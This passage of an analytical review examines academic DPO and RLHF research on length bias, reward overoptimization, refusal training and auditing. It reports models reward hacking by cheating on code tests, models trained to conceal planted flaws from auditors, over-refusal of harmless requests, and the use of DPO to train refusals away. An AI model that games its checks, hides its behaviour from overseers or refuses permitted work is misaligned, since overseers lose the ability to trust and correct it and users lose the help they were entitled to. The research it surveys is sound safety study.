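|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long answers to questions) | 98% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 47% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (dialogue) | 73% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates are against the fine-tuned model that PPO started from. A reward that ignored the content of the answers did about as well as one fitted to tens of thousands of preferences, at least according to an LLM judge that may itself favour longer answers.

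The length reward did more than add words, though. On WebGPT, training on it produced answers that averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons. The longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the original model kept the answers from becoming repetitive, so the model had to lengthen them with more description. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53%.

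Park and colleagues' remedy, R-DPO, was to subtract a small amount $\alpha$ from the reward for every token, which adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat r$ is DPO's implicit reward and $|y|$ is an answer's length. Suppose the chosen answer is 40 tokens longer than the rejected one and $\alpha$ = 0.01. At the start of training, the extra term is 0.4, and the weight on that pair falls from 0.5 to σ(−0.4) = 0.40. If the chosen answer were 40 tokens shorter, the weight would rise to 0.60. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the annotator chose the shorter answer.

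This made answers much shorter without significantly changing the win rate, even though GPT-4 was the judge. The win rate was nearly 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on the Reddit summaries than for ordinary DPO runs that produced equally short answers. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that another correction shortened answers by 10–40% while improving performance.

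Correcting for length did not stop overoptimization, however. When Rafailov and colleagues added the same penalty to their 2.8-billion-parameter runs, quality still rose and then fell, and the decline may even have been worse. Length was harder to correct in PPO, where Singhal and colleagues tried several changes and none worked on all three datasets. For example, rescaling the reward cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 128 with almost no loss in win rate, but on RLCD the corrected model won only 41% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

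### Can several reward models catch each other's mistakes?

A more general remedy is to train several reward models and hope that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues at the University of Cambridge and University College London tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They copied Gao and colleagues' setup with public models and trained five reward models on the same pairs, changing only the random seed. In some runs they also mislabelled 25% of the pairs, because human annotators disagree on about that share.

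They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty $\lambda$ times the variance. Suppose four of the models score an answer at 2 and the fifth mistakenly scores it at 7, while all five score a second answer at 2.5. The first answer wins by the mean, 3 to 2.5, but loses by the lowest score, 2 to 2.5. It also loses by the penalized mean with $\lambda$ = 0.5, 1 to 2.5, because its variance of 4 lowers its score by 2.

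With best-of-$n$ sampling, the two cautious rules prevented overoptimization even with 12,500 answers to choose from. Ensembles also improved the final true reward by up to about 30% over a single reward model, or about 75% with the mislabelled pairs. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

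Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They used human preferences instead of a gold model's labels. In one best-of-$n$ test on Reddit summaries, a single reward model achieved a win rate of 85.3%. An ensemble whose members differed only in their fine-tuning achieved 87.3%, and one whose members were pretrained separately achieved 90%.

The team also found mistakes that all the reward models shared. After the model was trained for helpfulness, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. When the team rewarded factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Combining the scores doesn't help, whatever the method, if every reward model in the ensemble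 is wrong in the same direction.

Pretraining five models separately also takes a lot of compute, though the Google team released its models for others to use. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a design that needs less compute, in which one reward model has three output layers, and finds that it performs about as well as three full reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several newer remedies, including averaging the parameters of reward models trained under different conditions.

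### Safety research or quality control?

A critic can object that overoptimization makes products worse, so companies would study it anyway, and that fixing it makes models more useful. The papers give this objection good support. Coste and colleagues present better performance as one of the main benefits of ensembles. Park and colleagues end by hoping that open models could match companies' models once developers correct for length. Neither group tested for harmful behaviour, and when Feuer and colleagues tested R-DPO, it slightly lowered their model's safety score. These remedies therefore don't clearly pass the differential-progress test.

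The reply is that a trained system exploiting its measure of success is a central safety concern, whatever else it affects. If people can't directly check what a capable system does, they will have to rely on an indirect measure and know how far to trust it. Gao and colleagues gave this as a reason for their study, which they hoped would help to avoid "dangerous misalignment of future AI systems". Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and the Center for AI Safety supported the laboratories behind Rafailov and colleagues' paper, so some safety funders apparently agreed.

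The reply is convincing for the measurements of when and why quality falls, which pass the failure test, but weaker for the remedies. Companies have good reason to fix answers that are too long, because users notice them. They have less reason to fix a failure that looks like success to everyone who checks. The researchers could detect overoptimization in these experiments only because they had a gold model or a separate judge to compare with. It is an open question whether a length penalty or an ensemble would help with failures that nobody can see.

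### Did later research on reward hacking build on this?

Researchers often use "reward hacking" for the wider problem of a system earning reward without doing the intended task. Since 2025, much of the work on reward hacking has studied reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the model's output, for example by running tests on its code. Some of this work has little to do with the preference literature, though research on reward models continues directly from that literature.

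The clearest continuation is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, at MIT. Gao and colleagues had found that more preference data reduces overoptimization, but they had no clean law for how much. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

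where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 41%, even if $K$ is large enough. The formula also tells developers roughly how far to let a model move: $K$ should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. If it grows faster, they risk overoptimization.

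Research on checkable tasks still compares a proxy with the truth. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses a number puzzle in which the proxy is whether the model's code passes the tests and the truth is whether the arithmetic is right. When about 1.2% of the fine-tuning examples demonstrated cheating, reinforcement learning amplified the cheating until the proxy reward rose and the true reward collapsed. The models then cheated on other coding benchmarks too. This is worse than long-winded summaries, but the two rewards diverge in much the same way. The paper's introduction presents it as a follow-up to 2025 research on coding agents, not to the work on reward models.

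*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) is closer to the older research. It cites Gao and colleagues among several earlier studies of reward hacking, and it also compares a known true reward with deliberately flawed ones. The true reward comes from access-control rules that a program can evaluate exactly, so the experiment needs no gold model. Training on one of the flawed rewards lowered the true reward in every repeat of the experiment.

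Other papers draw on different sources and use different remedies. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, takes its definition of reward hacking from papers published in 2016 and 2022, before DPO existed. The test rebuilds the agent's program from source and prevents the agent's code from reading the expected outputs or changing the reward file. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) adds a monitor that looks for suspicious shortcuts during training and corrects the reward. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known loopholes in a task so that a program can detect when a model uses one.

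An ensemble of reward models would help little in these settings, because the weakness is usually a gap in the test or in the security around it. Most of the engineering had to start from scratch. The earlier research mainly contributed the practice of measuring the true reward separately and watching for the point where it diverges from the proxy. That practice comes more from OpenAI's 2022 study than from the university work on DPO.

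## What did it find out about refusals?

A developer who wants a model to refuse dangerous requests can train it on preference pairs in which the chosen answer is a refusal. A group at Princeton University found that such training can make a model refuse less often, although one would expect it to do more for safety than general chat data, which barely changed safety scores in two of Feuer and colleagues' three DPO runs. University researchers led most of the work on refusals, and much of it concerns DPO itself, so it is a better example than sycophancy or overoptimization for people who argue that academic research on preference optimization counts as safety research.

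### Training that backfired

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, and used DPO to make them refuse more. They followed a common procedure:

1. Take unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public test of refusals, and keep 15% of them for testing.
2. Have the model write two answers to each prompt.
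3. Have a judge model label each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal beats an answer that complies, and a reward model breaks ties.
4. Train the model on these pairs with DPO.

On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. Razin and colleagues weren't trying to keep these models helpful, so the drop can't be explained by the trade-off developers often make, accepting fewer refusals in exchange for a more helpful model.

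The models' existing caution seems to have caused the problem. They refused both times on over 70% of the prompts, and on those pairs DPO was teaching them to prefer one way of refusing to another.

### Why a chosen answer can become less likely

The explanation is likelihood displacement, the fall in a chosen answer's probability that the DPO loss allows as long as the rejected answer falls further. In this invented example, a model has to answer a question in one word, and the training pair favours "No" over "Never":

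| Answer | Before training | After, with displacement | After, as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| "Never" (rejected) | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| "Yes" | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| DPO loss (β = 0.1) | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

With displacement, the log-ratio is ln(0.30/0.40) = −0.29 for "No" and ln(0.05/0.35) = −1.95 for "Never". The gap of 1.66 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.61. The intended result has the same gap and therefore the same loss, so a developer who watched only the loss could not tell that the model now usually says "Yes".

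Razin and colleagues produced real cases of this by training small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that gained included "No" and "Never". Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

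Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on models with too little capacity, on long answers, or on training examples that interfere with each other. None of these is necessary, since it happened with one prompt and one-word answers. The Princeton group traced it instead to the way models represent words. A model stores a list of numbers, or vector, $w_z$ for each word $z$. In a simplified mathematical version of training on a one-word pair, the log-probability of any other word changes at the rate

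$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(z\mid x) = a\,\langle w_z,\ w_{\text{chosen}} - w_{\text{rejected}}\rangle + c$$

where $a$ is positive, $c$ is the same for every such word, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results.

Suppose the vectors have just two numbers, the first for how negative a word is and the second for how common it is. "No" is (2, 1) and "Never" is (2, −1), so their difference is (0, 2). The negative meaning cancels out because both words share it. "Yes", at (−2, 1), scores 2 against this difference, while "Hardly", at (2, 0), scores 0. "Yes" therefore gains more, although "Hardly" is much closer in meaning to the chosen word. Two refusals probably cause trouble for the same reason, since the training signal comes from how they differ and not from the refusal they share.

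### Finding the harmful pairs

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts how much displacement a pair will cause. They call it the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and the rejected answer. If $H_w$ is (3, 1) and $H_l$ is (3, 0), the score is 9 − 10 = −1. If $H_l$ is instead (−1, 2), the score is −1 − 10 = −11. The first pair is more similar, so it has the higher score and should cause more displacement.

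To test this, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group. The higher a group's score, the more its chosen answers fell in probability. In the lowest-scoring group, the chosen answers became more probable, as developers intend. The amount of wording shared by the two answers in a pair did not predict displacement, so a simple text comparison would have missed the problem.

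The score also depends on the answers' lengths. Doubling the length of the rejected answer in the first example might change $H_l$ to (6, 0) and raise the score to 8. For the refusal data, the researchers therefore used a version that divides by the answers' lengths. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, DPO raised the refusal rates of both models instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when they kept more than that, refusal rates fell again.

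Adding a term to the loss that makes the model imitate the chosen answers also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. Pairs in which both answers refused, or both complied, tended to have the highest scores, and training on either kind of pair alone reduced refusals. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit by keeping only pairs with one refusal and one answer that complied, without calculating any scores.

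Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement always does this kind of damage, and they point out that DPO has often worked well for general instruction-following. They tested refusals on only two fairly small models. Displacement might help explain why Tülu 3's safety scores fell during DPO at every size, but those runs changed many other things at once.

### How deep refusal training goes

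Even a model that refuses reliably may have learned something superficial. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) at Princeton and Google DeepMind, examined Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and Google's Gemma 7B. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

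These stock phrases prevent most harmful answers even in models with no safety training. The base version of Llama 2, which has had none, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The rate for Gemma's base model fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had presumably learned from ordinary text that someone who begins by declining doesn't usually go on to help. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than to begin its answers with a refusal.

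Qi and colleagues then checked whether the chat models had taken this shortcut. They measured how differently the chat model and its base model would continue a harmful answer from each token. The two differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Safety training had changed how answers begin but had done little to stop a harmful answer already under way.

The researchers attribute this to gaps in each stage of training. People who write examples for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally write answers that start to help with something harmful and then refuse. In RLHF, once the model's answers almost always start with a refusal, training rarely penalizes what would follow a different start. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers the more general explanation that models write one token at a time and tend to stay consistent with what they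 have already written.

Deeper training seems possible. Qi and colleagues added examples in which an answer begins badly and then turns into a refusal, and this often made models more robust. To stop models from refusing harmless requests, *FalseReject* (2025) used supervised fine-tuning on examples with structured reasoning. The effects extended well beyond the first five tokens, further than in the companies' own chat versions of the same models. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) trains a model to assess a request before committing to a decision, which spreads the effect of training across the assessment. It still describes current safety training as shallow, so the problem has lasted more than two years.

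### What DPO changes inside a model

Research on how models work internally has found something similar. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), of the University of Michigan, Harvard and the University of Sydney, studied how DPO makes a model less toxic. They trained GPT-2 medium, a small, old model that continues text rather than chatting, on 24,576 pairs of continuations. Each pair had one ordinary and one toxic continuation, and training converged after about 6,000 pairs.

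DPO cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke offensive text, with only a small loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary writing. Before training, the researchers had located vectors in the model's weights that make toxic words more likely when activated. DPO barely changed these vectors or any other part of the model, but many tiny changes across its layers added up to a shift in its internal state, so the toxic vectors were activated less often.

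Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it. This matters for safety because a developer who sees only polite output might assume the ability is gone. The finding also suggests why safety training can be fragile, but a model of this size that never refuses anything is weak evidence about how a modern assistant works.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) studied four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the earlier explanation, weaker activation of a few toxic neurons, was incomplete. Researchers have since asked similar questions about refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), which compares how different training methods shape refusal inside a model, cites work in which as few as 5% of neurons accounted for over 90% of the causal effect on safety behaviour. If safety depends on such a small part of a model, a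 training method that spreads it more widely could be valuable.

### Refusing too much

A model that refuses everything will never help with a harmful request, so a low rate of harmful answers doesn't show that training worked. Researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model turns down. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. OR-Bench has about 81,000 prompts, including one that asks for the steps to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes. People may disagree about whether a model should answer that, so over-refusal scores depend partly on which requests a benchmark's designers considered harmless.

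In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), at Umeå University and the University of Grenoble Alpes, measured harm, over-refusal and helpfulness together. They fine-tuned eight open base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, then trained each one with several preference methods on a public safety dataset. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B, with the average of all eight models in brackets:

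| Training | Harmful requests answered (HarmBench) | Harmless requests refused (OR-Bench) | Helpfulness, 1 to 5 (AlpacaEval prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 39.1% (39.6%) | 1.9% (1.9%) | 4.40 (4.31) |
| DPO | 3.2% (4.8%) | 29.9% (31.7%) | 4.05 (3.93) |
| IPO | 9.9% (26.3%) | 2.5% (4.0%) | 4.29 (4.30) |
| SafeDPO | 4.3% (5.1%) | 21.9% (20.6%) | 3.13 (3.15) |
| Suan | 8.2% (11.6%) | 3.6% (4.0%) | 4.46 (4.37) |

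DPO greatly reduced harmful answers in this study, whereas it had increased them in the Princeton study. The preference pairs probably explain much of the difference, because Cherednichenko and Klypa paired safe answers with unsafe ones. But the model trained with DPO also refused about 30% of harmless requests. In the run they examined, the chosen answers still lost probability during DPO. Some of that probability may have gone to blunter refusals, which would fit the rise in over-refusal, though this is a guess.

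SafeDPO, a 2025 method, uses labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. It swaps the two answers if the chosen one is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe. In this experiment it was about as safe as DPO and refused fewer harmless requests, but its answers were much less helpful. IPO looked good on Llama, but on the other seven models it let through 19% to 35% of harmful requests.

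Suan, the method that Cherednichenko and Klypa propose, adds a penalty that grows when the probability of either answer moves away from its value under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Suan}} = -\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} + \tau\right) + \beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\log\cosh\left(\frac12\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

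The first part widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Its effect weakens once the chosen answer is ahead, and $\tau$ sets how soon. The second part penalizes a fall in the chosen answer's probability even if the rejected answer's probability falls further, which directly discourages displacement.

Compared with fine-tuning alone, Suan cut Llama's harmful answers by 31 percentage points while helpfulness hardly changed. Llama's score on the MMLU exam went from 57.6 to 57.1. Mistral and OLMo lost three to five points on that exam, so the method didn't make models safer by making them more capable. This is close to what the differential-progress test requires, and papers about a new loss typically report nothing comparable.

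The comparison with other methods is less reliable. Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned Suan's settings, partly on its AlpacaEval results, but used published defaults for the other methods. They did not use HarmBench or OR-Bench for tuning. They left resistance to adversarial prompts for future work, so the 8.2% may understate how often a determined user would succeed.

### Was the field only repairing its own method?

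A critic can reply that likelihood displacement is a fault in DPO, and that finding and fixing it only gets developers to where they thought they already were. A score for identifying the pairs that cause this fault would be unnecessary if nobody used DPO. On this view, university groups created a problem by promoting a low-compute method and then counted the repairs as safety research.

Some of the follow-up work fits this description. It treats the weakness that had made models comply with unsafe requests as another problem to fix to improve chat scores. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, by Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) at Tencent and Peking University, gives less weight to words that the chosen and rejected answers share. It reports gains over DPO of up to 8.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.0 on Arena-Hard. Its other main tests were MT-Bench and Llama Guard, a safety classifier. In *Towards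 Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), at three Chinese universities, describe the falling reward of chosen answers as a known issue. Their remedy is to cut both answers to the length of the shorter one, which raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by up to 11.8 points.

The objection is weaker against Razin and colleagues. Llama 3, Mixtral, Zephyr and Tülu 2 all went through DPO or a close relative, and other people build products on such models. It matters how a widely used method fails, whoever introduced it. Car safety engineers also spend much of their time on problems that cars created. A company that tracked refusals would notice a drop like the one in Llama, but might not guess that training on pairs of two refusals had caused it. The study passes the failure test because it traces a loss of safety to a specific cause and tests a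 remedy. Danqi Chen, one of SimPO's three authors, also co-wrote the study, so at least one person who developed a DPO variant helped find out how such methods fail.

Razin and colleagues' analysis covers DPO, IPO, SLiC and several other losses that widen the gap between two answers, and they extend it to SimPO. They leave KTO and ORPO for future work. Their diagnosis probably doesn't carry over to RLHF in the same form, because there the model writes new answers during training. If the model started saying "Yes" to dangerous requests, a decent reward model would score those answers badly.

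Shallow refusal training also occurs with methods other than DPO. Qi and colleagues found it in companies' chat models and attributed it to supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, which the large laboratories used before DPO existed. A company that trains only with reinforcement learning can ignore the CHES score, but it still has reason to check how far into an answer its safety training has an effect.

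## Did its tools and its researchers carry over to safety work?

Many papers on preference optimization contain no safety results. They could still have helped if safety researchers later used their methods and software, or if the students who wrote them moved into safety research, as Christiano's argument about practical skill would suggest. Later safety studies offer fairly good evidence that the tools carried over, although companies and non-profits built most of the software. The evidence that students moved into safety research is much weaker.

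### Who built the shared tools?

Five tools come up often in this field:

- TRL is a library from the company Hugging Face, with ready-made code for PPO, DPO and related methods. It dates from 2020, three years before DPO.
- The Alignment Handbook, also from Hugging Face, collects complete training recipes, including the one for Zephyr.
- OpenRLHF is an open-source framework for larger models. *OpenRLHF* (2024) describes training at more than 70 billion parameters, with support for DPO and KTO as well as reinforcement learning.
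- Open-Instruct is the training code that the Allen Institute for AI uses for its Tülu models.
- RewardBench is a test of reward models that Lambert and others at the Allen Institute launched in March 2024.

A company or a non-profit was behind at least four of the five tools. University researchers deserve credit for the DPO loss, but less for the software that made it easy to use. More than 13,500 volunteers produced the OpenAssistant dataset, which has 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings. In May 2024, Lambert described it as still the only human dataset of its size that anyone had released.

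The software saves a lot of work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a TRL script for online DPO, in which the model writes fresh answers during training and a reward model ranks them. The script has fewer than 30 lines, and most of them are settings. A safety researcher can therefore modify a model for an experiment without knowing much about reinforcement learning.

Any single library would have been easy to replace, though. *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), a survey, lists nine such frameworks. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025), typical of the safety studies that relied on one, used TRL to run DPO on a public safety dataset. Without TRL, its researchers could have used another library or written the few lines of the DPO loss themselves.

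RewardBench has a more direct link to safety. It gives a reward model a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer, and checks whether the chosen one gets the higher score. One of its four categories is safety, which covers harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Lambert's slides show that some reward models handled both well, while others favoured refusing everything or answering everything. It is useful to know this before training a chatbot, because a reward model that always favours refusals would probably make it refuse too much.

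By May 2024, the best open reward model scored 89.7% on safety but only 65.8% on the Chat Hard category, where guessing would give 50%. One Chat Hard prompt asks for a metaphor about stars, and the rejected answer is a good metaphor about the moon. Lambert thought Chat Hard was the only category from which researchers could still learn much. If he was right, the safety category had within about two months lost much of its value for comparing the best reward models.

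### Flawed models for auditors to examine

A DPO variant made a clearer difference in alignment auditing, where investigators search a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. To find out whether an auditing method works, researchers need models whose flaws they already know. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They picked one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests.
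2. They taught the model this behaviour. One version learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. Another learned from 40,000 invented documents about a model that had it.
3. They trained the model not to confess, because many of the models admitted to their behaviour when asked. One copy of each version went through supervised fine-tuning on answers with the confessions edited out. Another copy went through KTO, which used the edited answers as good examples and the original confessions as bad ones.

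An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. KTO reduced confessions more than fine-tuning did, and it made the models harder to audit. The agent's average success rate across all the auditing tools was 51.3% on models trained on documents and fine-tuned, and 22.2% on models trained on conversations and put through KTO.

The choice of training method also affected which auditing tools looked useful. Some of the tools let the agent examine or alter the model's internal activity. The table shows how much these tools changed the agent's success rate, on average, compared with an agent that could only chat with the model:

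| Training against confession | Behaviour learned from documents | Behaviour learned from conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +6.7 points | roughly no change |
| KTO | −3.5 points | −3.8 points |

With fine-tuning alone, Sheshadri and colleagues would have concluded that looking inside a model helps or at least does no harm. The KTO models gave them a reason to doubt this. The study therefore provides the comparison that the contribution test requires, between what researchers found with KTO and what they would have concluded without it.

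KTO itself may not have been essential. The researchers had confessions and matching edited answers, so they could probably have used DPO instead. Learning from bad examples as well as good ones seems to have mattered more, and that is a feature of preference optimization in general. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that flaws planted by narrow training may be easier to find than flaws that arise more diffusely, so the models may not be realistic targets even after KTO.

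### Tracing a flaw to its training data

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) found a realistic flaw in OLMo 2, an earlier model family from the Allen Institute. DPO had made the 7-billion-parameter model more willing to answer harmful requests when the user added an innocent instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Before DPO, the model almost always refused with or without the extra instruction. Ordinary safety tests tend to miss this flaw because they include the harmful request without such an instruction. Xiao was at the California Institute of Technology and Aranguri at Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

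They wanted to know which of the 378,341 preference pairs were responsible. They described the change in behaviour by a vector $v_b$, the difference in the model's average internal activity between the answer it gave after DPO and the answer it gave before. They described each pair by a vector $v_d$, the same difference between its chosen and rejected answers. They then scored the pair by how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

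$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{v_b \cdot v_d}{\lVert v_b\rVert\,\lVert v_d\rVert}$$

Suppose $v_b$ is (3, 1). A pair with $v_d$ = (2, 1) scores 7/7.07 = 0.99, so training on it pushes the model almost exactly toward the new behaviour. A pair with $v_d$ = (−1, 2) scores −1/7.07 = −0.14 and probably contributed little to that behaviour.

Using the method, Xiao and Aranguri found pairs in which the chosen answer helped with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The developers had not added these pairs deliberately. They had collected answers from 20 models and used GPT-4o to grade them, and some of the resulting labels favored the harmful answer. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs and repeating the DPO stage reduced the rate of harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced it by 78%.

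Repeating the training required the preference data, the training framework and the model from just before DPO. According to Xiao and Aranguri, OLMo was the only recent, competitive model family that offered all three. Without OLMo, they would probably have had to plant a flaw in a model, and they worry that methods tested on planted flaws may fail on real ones.

The objection that such work only repairs DPO's own damage is weaker here than for likelihood displacement, because the fault was in the labels, and a reward model trained on the same pairs could have learned the same mistake. The method's ranking step is also cheap, at about $30 of computing time, compared with $320 for an older method and $500 for an LLM judge.

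### What else open training runs made possible

Several other safety studies, including Yang and colleagues' study of sycophancy through training, used models that the Allen Institute had released from different stages of training. The developers of most commercial models don't release intermediate versions, so researchers doing this kind of study usually have no substitute for the Allen Institute's models.

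Huang and Cai predicted a released model's sycophancy from its DPO checkpoint, and they suggest that an auditor with little time could use the checkpoint to choose which questions to test first. For Tülu 3 70B, 90% of the questions chosen this way were among the 20% most sensitive to pressure in the finished model, compared with about half for a differently trained model with the same base. A company could do this with its own intermediate models even if outsiders can't.

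*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) used Olmo 3 to study instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources or protection from being switched off. Such behaviour became less common during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The result covers one model family, one benchmark and one way of judging answers, and the paper warns against treating it as evidence that such training is safe.

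Other researchers reused the recipe. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because their training text says so much about AI systems behaving badly. The team, mostly from Geodesic Research, the universities of Cambridge and Oxford, and UK AISI, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different mixtures of text. They then had the models choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of invented situations. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on the main set of questions. When synthetic documents about AI systems acting well made up about 1% of the training text, the rate was 9%.

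Tice and colleagues tested whether later training would erase this difference by putting all their models through the same further training, with Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and its DPO recipe. After that training, the rates were 34% and 9% under a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The shared recipe let them test this without inventing their own version of standard training, which critics could have called unrealistic. Still, choosing an action in a multiple-choice question is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

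The borrowed recipe also reflected its designers' priorities. In the models that had read about well-behaved AI, misalignment rose slightly after the further training. Tice and colleagues think this happened because Olmo 3's safety examples concern misuse and toxic language, while their own questions concern deception and the pursuit of power. Researchers who adopt shared data may therefore train models to avoid the problems that product developers care about and neglect the ones the researchers want to study.

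### DPO inside an experiment

Researchers can also use DPO as an experimental treatment. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) examines whether sycophancy and lying rely on the same mechanisms inside a model. In one experiment, the researchers used DPO to train copies of two small models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B, to disagree with users who held a wrong opinion. They also trained placebo copies on the same prompts for the same number of steps, but randomly shuffled the chosen and rejected labels so that there was no consistent preference to learn.

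A control model trained on shuffled preference labels lets the researchers separate the effect of learning to disagree from the effect of any training at all. Shuffling the labels leaves everything else about the preference pairs unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning on single answers has no labels to shuffle, so it would need a different control.

In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues used DPO and a modified version of OpenRLHF to give models a lasting character. For each of 11 characters, they wrote about ten first-person statements, for example about the assistant's sense of humour. A larger model followed these statements to write the chosen answers, while the small model in training wrote the rejected ones without seeing the statements. After DPO, the small model also trained on its own reflections about its character.

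Maiya and colleagues compared their character training with two alternatives, describing the character in a system prompt and adding a vector to the model's internal activity (activation steering). The trained models stayed in character better under prompts designed to make them drop it, and they lost little or no general ability. One of the characters puts the flourishing of humanity first and another sabotages the user while seeming helpful, so the method could help both to make models safer and to study unsafe ones. Companies already did this kind of training in private, and the open version lets outsiders examine it.

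DPO isn't always the right choice. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three failed attempts to use it to teach a small Brazilian-Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. In one attempt, the model learned to tell chosen from rejected answers almost perfectly, but its own answers did not change. The project then switched to supervised fine-tuning on safety examples. The paper recommends reading what a model writes after DPO instead of trusting the training statistics.

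### The same tools outside safety research

None of this software is specific to safety. A company can use TRL to make a sales assistant more persuasive as easily as a university group can use it to study refusals. Companies such as Nvidia and Liquid AI also use DPO, so safety studies may be only a small share of the work done with such tools.

The tools can also weaken safeguards. Someone who swaps the labels in a refusal dataset can use the same DPO code to train refusals away. The mislabelled pairs in OLMo 2 did this by accident on a small scale. Sheshadri and colleagues had to teach models to conceal their flaws to build their test, and they released the models and the training pipeline. Their work is useful to auditors, but someone could use the method to hide a flaw in a deployed model.

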